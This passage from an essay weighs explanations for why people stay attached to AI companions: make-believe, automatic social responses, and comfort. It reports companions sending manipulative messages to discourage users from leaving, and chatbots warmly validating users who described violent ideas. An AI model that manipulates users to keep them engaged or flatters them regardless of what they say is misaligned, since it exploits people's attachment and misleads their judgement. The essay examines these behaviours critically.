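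Users who leave are even harder to find, and surveys of current users miss them. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, each rates an assistant's honesty at six out of seven. After bad news, 60 still rate it at six and 40 drop to three, so the average falls to 4.8. If 30 of those 40 then delete the app, the ratings of the 70 who remain will average about 5.6. The company could truthfully report that its users' trust had hardly changed. A study that followed the original 100 would avoid this mistake, but outside researchers rarely know who a company's users are until something has gone wrong.

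### Attachment as make-believe

Some people do stay attached to a companion after learning a good deal about it. One explanation is that they were never deceived, because they are knowingly playing a game. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave a similar account of fiction in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). In one of his examples, children agree that tree stumps are bears, and they shriek and run when they come upon one, although they know it is wood. The stump is a prop, and the rules of the game determine what it stands for.

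A companion's messages could be props too. If the character writes that she missed her user, then within the game she did, and he can be touched by this without believing that software misses anyone. Learning who wrote the character's instructions would not spoil the game, just as learning a novelist's name does not spoil a novel. This would explain why reminders that a companion is software have so little effect. It would also explain why Replika's users, who had lost nothing by knowing that their characters were artificial, were so upset in 2023 when the characters refused to play along and the game ended.

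However, make-believe is supposed to stay within the game. Children who pretend that stumps are bears don't call a park ranger. Users of companions and assistants change their real lives because of what they read, and some Replika users were so distressed that moderators directed them to suicide prevention services. When Dorota, the kitchen manager, doesn't ring her brother, she isn't pretending. Novels change lives too, as a defender of this account can answer, but a reader who left her husband because a character advised it would have stopped treating the book as fiction. Make-believe also assumes that the player understands what the props are for. Nobody profits from how long the children play with a stump, but a company may earn more from a character that acts reluctant to say goodbye. The account fits openly romantic or fantastical role-play much better than requests for advice.

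### Social responses without belief

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people respond socially whenever a computer gives minimal cues, such as a voice or taking turns in conversation. On this view, users don't need to believe or pretend anything. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, apply the idea to current chatbots and describe schoolchildren who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy even with ELIZA, which offered far fewer cues than ChatGPT does.

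In the farewell experiment, the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the manipulative messages. About 75% had said again that they were leaving, and 43% had been polite about it. One person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." These people wanted to leave and knew they were talking to software, but still seemed reluctant to be rude to it. They may also have been polite because they could guess that the researchers would read the chat.

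Automatic responses to social cues may explain why people are briefly polite to a chatbot, and even how attachment begins, but something else has to sustain that attachment over a year. If social cues were enough, GPT-5 should have satisfied the people who were mourning GPT-4o, since it also took turns, remembered things and wrote in friendly sentences. They rejected it because it wasn't the one they knew. Replika's users likewise rejected a companion with the same name and face once its behaviour had changed. Both groups were attached to a particular character with a shared history, which takes memory and judgement as well as reflex. Knowledge can also weaken the automatic responses, since people who saw DISARM's tags were much harder to persuade.

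### Comfort whatever its source

The third and simplest explanation is that a person who feels calmer after talking to a companion really is calmer, and learning how the company trained it doesn't change that. Some Replika users have reported feeling less lonely, and De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness, although the three-week trial described earlier found no significant reduction on average. On this account, users can know everything about a companion and still have a good reason to stay, and the relationship might even pass Baier's test.

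Bhat and Long object that feeling understood is different from being understood. They call the first emotional plausibility, and they think a chatbot misleads people when it gives them this feeling without helping them remember that it understands nothing. Their point is strongest when a chatbot is warm whatever the user says, since a friend's approval is worth having partly because the friend would withhold it from a terrible plan. They found that Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm, supportive replies to users who described violent ideas.

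Someone who only wants to relax may be right to ignore this objection. The objection matters more when the comfort comes from a judgement, as it does for Dorota when the assistant tells her that her brother is being unreasonable.
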